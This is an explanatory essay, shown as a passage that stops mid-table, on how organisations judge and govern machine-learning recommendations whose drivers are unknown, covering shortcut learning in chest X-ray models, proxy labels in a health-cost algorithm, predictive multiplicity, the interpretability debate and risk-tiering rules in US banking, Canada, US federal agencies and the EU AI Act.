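# Acting on machine-learning recommendations without knowing what drives them: how organisations test, document, review and escalate

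## What drives a recommendation, and how a model can be right for the wrong reasons

Machine-learning models are computer programs whose rules come from patterns in past data rather than from a programmer. Banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to flag patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), employers to rank job candidates, and public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation. The model's output is a recommendation, which is a score, rank, label or proposed action that a person or process uses to make a decision. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, whether or not it built the model. Many of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person's credit, work, care, benefits or liberty.

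Often nobody at the organisation using a model can name the drivers of a particular recommendation. A driver, or decision factor, is an input or learned pattern without which the output would differ. A loan officer may know that the model put an applicant's risk of default at 14%, and that it did well on past loans, but not whether the 14% comes from the applicant's debts, a short job history or a quirk in how the bank records addresses. The bank still has to decide, and it can test the model on old cases, try it in live use, run software that is supposed to show the model's reasons, keep records, ask people to review the outputs, and send doubtful cases to someone with more authority. How useful these checks are depends on what can go wrong when nobody knows the drivers.

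### From past loans to a refusal

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 personal loans, showing what it knew about each on the day of the application (income, existing debt, the share of card limits in use, time in the current job) and what happened afterwards. The bank first chooses a label, the recorded quantity the model will predict. No database records "will not repay", so the bank uses a substitute such as "missed three payments in a row within two years". It sets some of the loans aside, and training software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely fit the labels of the rest. The bank then tests the model on the loans it set aside.

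A new applicant now gets a score of, say, 0.14, meaning an estimated 14% chance of missing three payments. To act on that score, the bank has to set a threshold, perhaps 0.10, and attach an action to it, such as refusing everyone above it. Where the bank sets the threshold depends on how much a bad loan costs it compared with turning away a good customer, which is a business judgement made outside the model. A full explanation of a refusal would therefore have to cover the choice of label and the threshold as well as the drivers of the score, which are the only part hidden inside the model.

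A few measures describe how well such a system works. If 100 of 1,000 applicants would default on a loan, those 100 are called the "positive" cases, because default is the event the model is built to detect, even though it is a bad outcome.

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (refused) | 70 | 110 |
| Below the threshold (approved) | 30 | 790 |

The 110 people whom the bank refuses although they would have repaid are false positives, and the 30 defaulters it approves are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the system catches, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The bank can raise it by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false positives. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, here 86%. A bank that approved everybody would have an accuracy of 90% but catch no defaulters.

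For this reason people who build models tend to report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false positives at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure whether they are accurate as probabilities, which is called calibration. A model is calibrated if, of the cases given a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration, and a threshold of 0.10 would then let through many people whom it stopped before.

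Tests on past data can mislead because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid (selective labels), and because the data can include information that would not be available on the day of the decision (leakage). Even without these problems, every measure above only compares outputs with labels, so a model could reach the same AUC with sensible drivers or absurd ones.

### Driving the score and causing the outcome

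People who have asked several lenders for credit in the past few months default more often than others, so a model fitted to loan records will probably give them higher risk scores. The applications drive the score but don't cause the default. People apply to many lenders because they are short of money, which is also why they miss payments. Some causes of default have no influence on the score. Job losses next spring will push many borrowers into default, but they can't affect today's scores because the bank cannot know about them yet.

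Claims about what drives a model's output need different evidence from claims about what causes the outcome. An analyst with access to the model can test whether an input drives the output by changing that input, leaving the others alone and running the model again. Such experiments, however thorough, can't show whether something causes the outcome. To find that out, somebody has to change it in the world, or find a situation in which chance changed it, and observe what happens to people.

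A driver can be useful without being a cause. The number of recent applications may predict default well for years, as long as whatever links it to default stays in place. It stops working if borrowers learn to space out their applications, or if the bank expands into a country where everybody shops around. More awkwardly, acting on the recommendation could also change the outcome itself. A deployer can ask how stable these links are only if it knows the drivers.

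### Why the drivers stay hidden, and how often

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as those used for credit scoring and fraud detection. The first is secrecy, where a company or state does not disclose how its system works, for example to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, because most of the people who act on the outputs do not have the specialist skill needed to read code and statistical models. The third is complexity. A machine-learning model may combine many inputs in ways that fit the data well but do not match any reasoning a person could follow, so even an expert with full access to the system cannot explain in ordinary terms why one case scored higher than another.

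The remedy depends on whether the deployer faces secrecy, a lack of expertise or complexity. A contract or a court order can end secrecy, and a bank can hire statisticians, but neither does much about complexity. Gradient boosting, the most common type of model among British financial firms in 2024, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Anyone can read a single tree, but the sum of several hundred is not readable, even to a customer who has the whole file.

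That figure comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only "partial understanding" of the AI they used and 34% "complete understanding". The main reason for partial understanding was that firms knew the systems they had bought less well than the ones they had built. Bought systems made up a third of all uses, and about two thirds of uses in human resources and in risk and compliance. Of the firms that used AI, 81% also used some method meant to explain its outputs, so a firm can use such a method without claiming to understand its AI completely.

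The regulators published the next edition, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, and 86% of respondents used AI, up from 75%. The gap between what firms say they know about bought systems and about their own is clearer in this edition. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves and 24% claimed it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. Third-party products had also grown from 35% to 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the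 largest effect on the business.

These are firms' descriptions of themselves, and each respondent decided what counted as "deep" or "complete". Readers also cannot infer a trend in understanding from the two surveys, because the published categories differ and the regulators warned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison. Still, over half of the systems that matter most to these firms now come from outside, and only about one respondent in four claims to know outside systems well. In Burrell's terms, much of this opacity probably comes from secrecy and missing expertise, which money and bargaining power could reduce. Complexity would remain a source of opacity in the systems that firms built in-house.

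This matters because a model can test well while relying on the wrong factors. The best-known cases come from medicine, where researchers had the data to discover the problem.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but has no stable link to the outcome elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks, layered models that work directly on the pixels, to recognise pneumonia, then tested them on new images from both the hospitals that supplied the training data and other hospitals.

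The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.931 on images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The gap arose because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% of the NIH images, so the network could score well by recognising the hospital. Sorting the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images, because machines, image processing and the markers that technicians place in the frame differ from one hospital to another.

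This shows that the network could have based its predictions on the hospital. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built new training sets in which only the rate of pneumonia at the two sites varied. With equal rates, performance carried over to Indiana. With a tenfold difference, performance improved on images from the two original sites but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital, because the researchers changed only the factor that makes the shortcut useful, and the results changed with it. The shortcut also improved the ordinary test result, so a developer choosing between models on held-out images from the same two hospitals would have picked the worse one.

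The COVID-19 pandemic produced a wave of similar models within months. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on the kind of pooled public data that many research groups were using, in which the infected and uninfected patients came largely from different sources. The networks scored very well on held-out images but much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers found that the networks relied on text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders, alongside some real signs of disease. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a 2021 paper from Lombardy, describes a cruder flaw in earlier work. Most of the published models it discusses used uninfected images from a well-known database of children aged one to five and infected images from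 adults. A network could score well on such data by telling children's chests from adults'. The Lombardy team said this might have inflated the results but did not measure by how much.

Much larger and more general models have shown the same problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of that year, including GPT-5, on standard medical benchmarks, some of which pair a question with an image. With the images removed, the models often still answered correctly. The models could rely on cues in the wording of the question or the list of options, or on general medical knowledge about what is likely. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the benchmarks are partly at fault. But as with the X-ray networks of 2018, a hospital could not tell from a high score whether the image had driven the answers.

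### Asthma and the pneumonia model

Shortcuts fail when a model is used somewhere new. In the next case, however, the pattern held for the patients the model was meant for.

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of these rules was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

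Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model's prediction matched the records. Because of the danger, hospitals typically sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The label recorded deaths under the treatment patients had actually received, so a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low scores would have removed the care that kept those scores low.

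More data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients held back for testing had received the same intensive care, so a model that used the asthma pattern would have predicted deaths more accurately than one that ignored it. The researchers could have corrected the pattern they knew about, but they worried that the neural networks, trained on the same data, might contain similar patterns that did not appear in any readable rule. They therefore chose the less accurate logistic regression.

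Nobody was harmed, so the case is a near miss, and how many patients the neural network would have misdirected is unknown. Twenty years later Caruana's team went back to pneumonia data, with 14,199 patients and a newer type of model that shows the contribution of each input on a graph. They found the asthma effect again, along with an apparently protective effect of a history of heart disease, which very likely has the same explanation. The newer model was also about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. This weakens the idea that the researchers of the 1990s had to choose between accuracy and understanding, at least for records laid out as tables, where a readable model can give up little accuracy.

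### Health cost in place of health need

In both cases so far, the problem was the link between an input and the label, but the label itself can also be a problem. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that the model learns to predict in place of what the organisation cares about. The earlier label, "missed three payments in a row", is a mild example.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a much more serious case. American hospitals and insurers were using a commercial model to choose patients for programmes that gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and easier appointments. They wanted to find the patients who most needed care. Need is hard to measure, but insurers know what each patient costs, so the developer trained the model to predict the next year's health spending.

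Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The model worked as a predictor of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. Around the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled people automatically, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the white patients' 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than equally sick white patients, because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treated them. The model therefore gave them lower risk scores. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

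Race was not among the inputs, and a list of drivers would probably not have raised concern, because past diagnoses, prescriptions and bills are expected in a model of health risk. The model also did not rely on a shortcut like those in the X-ray cases, since the pattern held up in new data. The test results were good because the test used the same label as the training, so it could not reveal a flaw in that label. A second measure of what the hospital wanted, the count of chronic conditions, exposed the problem. With the developer's cooperation, the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84% without requiring any change to the inputs.

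### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several models usually fit the data about equally well, so even a developer with the right label and clean data cannot assume that the model the software picks has the right drivers.

D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained sets of models that were identical in design and data and differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point. The models in each set did almost equally well on the standard test, but their results differed on harder tests. Among models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, for instance, accuracy on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training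 data depended noticeably on the seed. Each model had learned its own mixture of patterns, and the standard test did not show which mixtures would remain reliable under new conditions. A shortcut like the one in the X-ray result therefore need not be the only way to fit the data, or even the best way. It may just be the one that a particular training run produced.

In a small example from July 2026, Li (*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, 2026) generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula. The formula starts at 850, adds 2.5 points for each unit of credit history, and subtracts 15 for each credit inquiry, 4 for each delinquency and up to 100 for the share of available credit in use. Five kinds of model trained on these data all achieved low error, but a standard attribution method, which credits each input with part of the output, gave somewhat different results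 for each. The true weight of credit history on the method's scale is 31.25, while the estimates for the five models ranged from 27.7 to 35.4. Inquiries ranked first and history second for all five models, but the order of the other two factors, delinquencies and credit in use, was reversed for two of them.

The differences are modest, and some may come from the attribution method or from small errors in the fit. But the setting is also very easy, because the formula is a plain sum with no noise and the four inputs are unrelated to one another. In real loan files, income, debt and job history overlap, so a model can use one in place of another with little loss of accuracy, and equally good models can differ far more.

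Several equally accurate models can give the same person different outputs, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank trains two models and tests both on the same 1,000 loans. Each gets 100 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. Model A relies mostly on how much of their card limits applicants have used, while model B relies mostly on how long they have been in their current job. If an applicant has used nearly all of her card limits but has held the same job for nine years, model A refuses her and model B approves her.

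The number of people in her position depends on how many errors the two models share. When there are only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If *a* and *b* are their error rates and *c* is the share of cases that both get wrong, they disagree on a share *a* + *b* − 2*c* of cases. With 40 shared errors in the 1,000 loans, that is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.08, or 12%. For those 120 people, the answer depends on which model the bank installed, and the test gives the bank no reason to prefer either. If the models shared no errors, the number would be 200.

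If many models are equally accurate, a bank can choose the one whose drivers it understands, or the one that treats groups of applicants more evenly. But it has to look for these alternatives, and a bank that buys a finished product from a vendor usually sees only one model.

This happens to real applicants too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university in which admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. The score reflected the applicant's predicted chance of admission, based on past decisions. The researchers built two models with the same inputs and method, but trained them on slightly different sets of past applications. The models performed about equally well overall, yet they gave more than 70% of applicants different scores. Some of these differences will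 have been a single step, such as a 6 instead of a 7, so the figure overstates how often an applicant's prospects looked meaningfully different. The models date from the 2021–22 admissions round, but the way they were built is not out of date.

For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's probability of admission, even when the two models' scores were far apart, so the arbitrary part of the score mostly did not affect admissions. This is only partly reassuring, because the officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never advanced or rejected anyone on the score alone. The bank in the example refuses everyone who scores above 0.10, so the choice between model A and model B decides the outcome for any applicant they place on opposite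 sides of that threshold.

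## Deciding how much must be understood before a model is used

A bank cannot trace every driver of every score before it lends, so somebody has to decide how much understanding each use requires. Researchers disagree about how much high-stakes decisions require. Some want only models that a person can read, others would accept an opaque model if it has passed demanding tests, and a third group doubts that predictions about individuals should settle such decisions at all.

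### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model, such as a points table or a short list of rules, is one a person can follow directly.

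Many organisations keep the opaque model and add software that explains it afterwards, often by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Rudin objected that if the simpler model matched the original in every case, the organisation could use it instead. If it doesn't match, the explanation is wrong for some people, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Organisations accept models they don't understand because they expect a readable model to be less accurate. Rudin argued that for data in tables with meaningful columns, the loss is usually small or nil. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 items of information, but on data from Broward County in Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. A defendant can check these rules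 himself, and a clerk's typing mistake is less likely to go unnoticed than it would be among 130 answers.

Rudin also had a reason to expect such rules to exist elsewhere. If many different models fit the same data about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. For any particular dataset this is a conjecture, which a deployer can test only by looking for a simple model. Rudin therefore suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A milder alternative would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

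The argument is weaker for images, sound and free text, which a points table can't handle. Rudin's group has built image models that show which stored examples they compare a picture with, but it is debatable how far a person can follow the comparison. Being able to read a model also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much to look at. This is a reason not to rely on readability to help a busy loan officer, but it is a weaker objection to Rudin's main claim, since an analyst who checks a model before launch may have weeks to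 do it.

The case for banning opaque models would fail if serious attempts at readable models kept proving much less accurate on tabular data. So far the pneumonia research suggests the opposite, since Caruana's later model was readable and about as accurate as the opaque models it was compared with.

### The case for testing over explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied with examples from the history of medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors were justified in prescribing both because they had evidence that the drugs helped. London thought medicine should treat models the same way, validating them carefully for a defined task and not using them beyond it.

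A correct but partial understanding can also mislead people. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats often come before sudden death. But a randomised trial reported by Echt and colleagues in 1991 found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo. London worries that readable models could mislead people in a similar way, because someone who sees that an input lowers a risk score may assume it also lowers the risk itself.

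Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, starting from the weaknesses of explanation tools. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model but not what in that part mattered, so the doctor supplies her own reason. They would keep such tools for developers looking for faults and base confidence in a model on thorough testing, including at other hospitals.

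Ghassemi also signed a recent restatement, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which has 49 signatories. They want experts to check a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making any claim about how it works internally. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence that can come from familiarity alone, from reliance, which is based on consistent results that people can check. But they also favour models that are readable from the start, and they repeat Rudin's point that a perfectly faithful copy of a model would leave nothing to explain. This is a position paper and reports no new trial. It is useful here mainly because it shows the camps agree that an explanation added afterwards does not make an untested model safe.

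The comparison with drugs is limited because a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital and human bodies change slowly, whereas a model's accuracy can depend on local habits that change within weeks. Regulators also expect randomised trials before they approve most drugs, but models have rarely had to meet that standard. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, found that 126 of 130 devices approved in the United States had been evaluated only in retrospective studies.

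The asthma rule is a problem for London's position, because a trial to expose it would have meant sending asthmatics home and counting how many died. A doctor found the problem by reading the rule, but only because she already knew that asthma was dangerous. She would miss a false pattern about which nobody had an opinion. The chest X-ray case supports London, because no interpretable alternative was available and images from a different hospital exposed the fault.

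Both sides could therefore learn from a study in which researchers plant known faults in models, then compare how many careful readers find with how many tests at new sites reveal. London's position would be weaker if readers kept finding faults that good trials had missed, and Rudin's would be weaker if readers rarely found those faults.

### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) questioned whether some of these models should exist at all. They criticised systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction, as when a court detains a defendant because of a risk score. They examined eight such applications and found seven recurring problems. Three appeared in the cases above: mismatched labels, changes in the population, and accurate predictions that lead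 to bad decisions. The other four are that many social outcomes are hard to predict, that software cannot repair all differences in performance between groups, that giving people a real chance to contest decisions reduces the promised savings, and that people change their behaviour once they know the score matters. On this view, neither a readable model nor a good test result is enough to justify using a model, as the health-cost model showed.

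There is strong evidence that some outcomes are hard to predict. Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables, and asked them to predict six outcomes, such as eviction and a child's school grades. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in two outcomes and about a twentieth in the other four. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs. Stronger methods might improve on this, but the data probably left out much of what determines these outcomes.

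Defenders of predictive models answer that the alternative is usually a human who also predicts, and does so badly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could jail up to 41.9% fewer defendants than the judges did with no rise in missed court dates, the risk the judges were supposed to weigh. With a potential gain that large, an organisation that rejects the model has to justify keeping the judges' errors. But the simulation doesn't show how judges would use the scores.

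Wisconsin's schools used a model for years to find pupils likely to drop out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and colleagues found that the model ranked pupils accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could have targeted help just as efficiently using information about schools and districts, without scoring individual children. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo used German data on long-term unemployment and found that expanding the capacity to help people often did more good than improving predictions.

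A randomised comparison of a score with a simple rule or with unaided staff, judged by what happens to people, would change minds here. The objection also suggests that a deployer could first ask whether predicting this outcome helps with the decision, then whether a readable model is good enough, and only then how much testing would justify an opaque one. The disagreement between Rudin and London can still remain, for example when an image model does well in trials and has no readable alternative.

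### How American bank supervisors sort models

Most organisations sort uses by risk and demand more evidence for the riskier ones, instead of reopening that debate for each model. American banks have one of the more developed schemes. Three federal supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, rewrote it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2 and replaced guidance from 2011.

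Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank first looks at a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. The bank also considers the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's outputs, which the bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. For an immaterial model, the bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight".

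What a bank has to understand before using a model depends on the use as well as on the model. Suppose it uses the same kind of loan-default model to approve $20 billion of loans and to decide who gets a brochure. The inherent risk is similar, but the size of the loans makes the first use far more material, so it should get closer checks.

The supervisors also expect effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. If such people had reviewed the health-cost model for its developer, they could have pointed out that cost was the wrong label and had it replaced.

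A bank normally checks whether a model's design is conceptually sound. An economist can do this for a model built on a theory of interest rates, but a model made up of several hundred decision trees is not based on a theory of borrowing. For such models, the supervisors accept that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical". This is sensible, but neither method fully replaces the check. Interpretability measures have weaknesses. Benchmarking can reveal applicants on whom equally accurate models disagree, but it can miss errors shared by models trained on the same bad label.

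A bank generally validates a model before first using it. It may start earlier for an urgent business need, provided that it pays closer attention to the model's limitations, tells the people concerned about them and adds controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. The guidance sets no fixed time limit on this early use. The principles also apply to bought models, even though a vendor may withhold its code, data or method. The bank should still learn how the product was designed and how it performs, have someone validate it, and compare its outputs with actual results. How much the bank can learn depends on what it negotiates with the vendor.

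### What the bank scheme leaves out

The supervisors define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are losses, misstated accounts and poor management decisions. They do not count harm to applicants separately. A small loan product whose model wrongly refuses 2,000 people could therefore rank as lower risk than a large one whose model makes harmless errors, although consumer and anti-discrimination law still apply to both.

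The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to matter to smaller banks only if those banks depend heavily on complex models or do unusual business. When the guidance was issued, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

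The guidance covers traditional statistical models and other machine learning. Its largest gap is that it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. For these newer systems, the supervisors say only that a bank's own risk management should decide what controls are needed. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticised the guidance for leaving banks to sort out the hardest cases themselves.

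On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term "super intelligence" follows an executive order of that autumn and covers what earlier documents call artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system to act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it mainly guides the questions examiners ask. Smaller banks may hear similar questions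 from state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### Two uses in Canada's scheme

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and amended in June 2025, applies when a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before launch, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives points for risk. Some questions concern the model, including whether it is a trade secret and whether its workings are difficult to explain. A model that is secret or hard to explain raises the score, but the department may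 still use the system.

| Level | Share of risk points | Expected effects | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | little or none, brief and reversible | the system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | moderate, probably reversible | expert review before launch; the system may still decide |
| III | 51–75% | high, hard to reverse | a person makes the final decision; the head of the department approves the system |
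| IV | 76–100% | very high, irreversible | a wider expert review; the Treasury Board approves the system |

A department might use one model to reorder office supplies and another to score benefit claims for possible fraud. The directive does not apply to the reordering model, because it makes no decision about anyone's rights. Staff would notice within days if it ordered too little paper, and the department can test it well against past orders, so it can be used for years without anyone knowing what drives its recommendations. If the model ordered vaccines instead, an error could do serious harm, but the directive still would not apply because no official would be deciding a person's case, so the department would have to set its own standard.

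The fraud score is harder to place because the result depends on how the department describes the decision. If payments stop while an investigator works through a claimant's file, the claimant may miss a rent payment. The answers about impact should reflect that, even though opening a file sounds minor.

Suppose the risk score comes to 55%, which is Level III. Departments also earn points on the questionnaire for safeguards, such as consultation and data quality checks, and a department that earns at least 80% of these points can take 15% off its risk score. That brings 55% down to about 47%, which is Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the claimant's rent is still as much at risk as before, and the discount can remove one of the protections that matter most to her. Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the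 result depends heavily on whether anyone questions their answers.

### American federal agencies

The American federal government uses a single threshold. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget defined AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also listed uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

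For these uses, agencies had a year from April 2025 to adopt minimum practices: testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a written waiver. These practices do not require a readable model, so the approach is closer to London's than to Rudin's.

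Much depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted. If investigators open a file whenever the fraud score is above a threshold, the score clearly meets the test. If the score is one of six things an investigator looks at, an agency could argue that it doesn't, but the agency would need good evidence that investigators really do weigh the other five.

### The European list and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act specifies which uses of AI are high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or benefits hard to detect. Its examples of high-risk uses include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Both fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that also includes systems public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential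 benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. A second high-risk category is AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, and they must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs. The law doesn't require readable models. A provider (the company that supplies the system) can argue that a listed use is not high-risk, for example because the system only does a narrow preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it probably wouldn't cover a benefit-fraud score. A provider that relies on it must still document its assessment and register the system, under simpler rules since the 2026 amendment.

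That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, moved the main high-risk rules for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to a shortage of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

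Critics disagree about whether the extra sixteen months will help. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only gained time. The delay does give providers a chance to use standards that were not ready in 2026. It also leaves people who are screened by CV filters or scored for benefits without the Act's high-risk protections for longer, although data-protection and discrimination law still apply.

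A system already in service before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could install a credit model in November 2027 and keep using it outside those rules for as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so an agency could keep running today's benefit-fraud score for more than three and a half years before the rules apply to it.

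## Testing a model on past data before anyone acts on it

A test on past data, also called an offline test, is usually the cheapest and safest way to check a model, because it uses cases that have already ended. The tester gives the model the information staff had about each case at the time, then compares its outputs with what happened later. The chest X-ray networks and the health-cost model did well on simple versions of this test despite their faults. A more demanding plan has several steps.

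| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Bad driver it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the use and the pass marks | the decision, the people affected, the cost of each error | a dated document with minimum results | none directly, but it stops anyone choosing a measure that hides one |
| Check the label | a sample of full records, judged again by specialists | rates of agreement | a proxy label, or a label that records what staff did |
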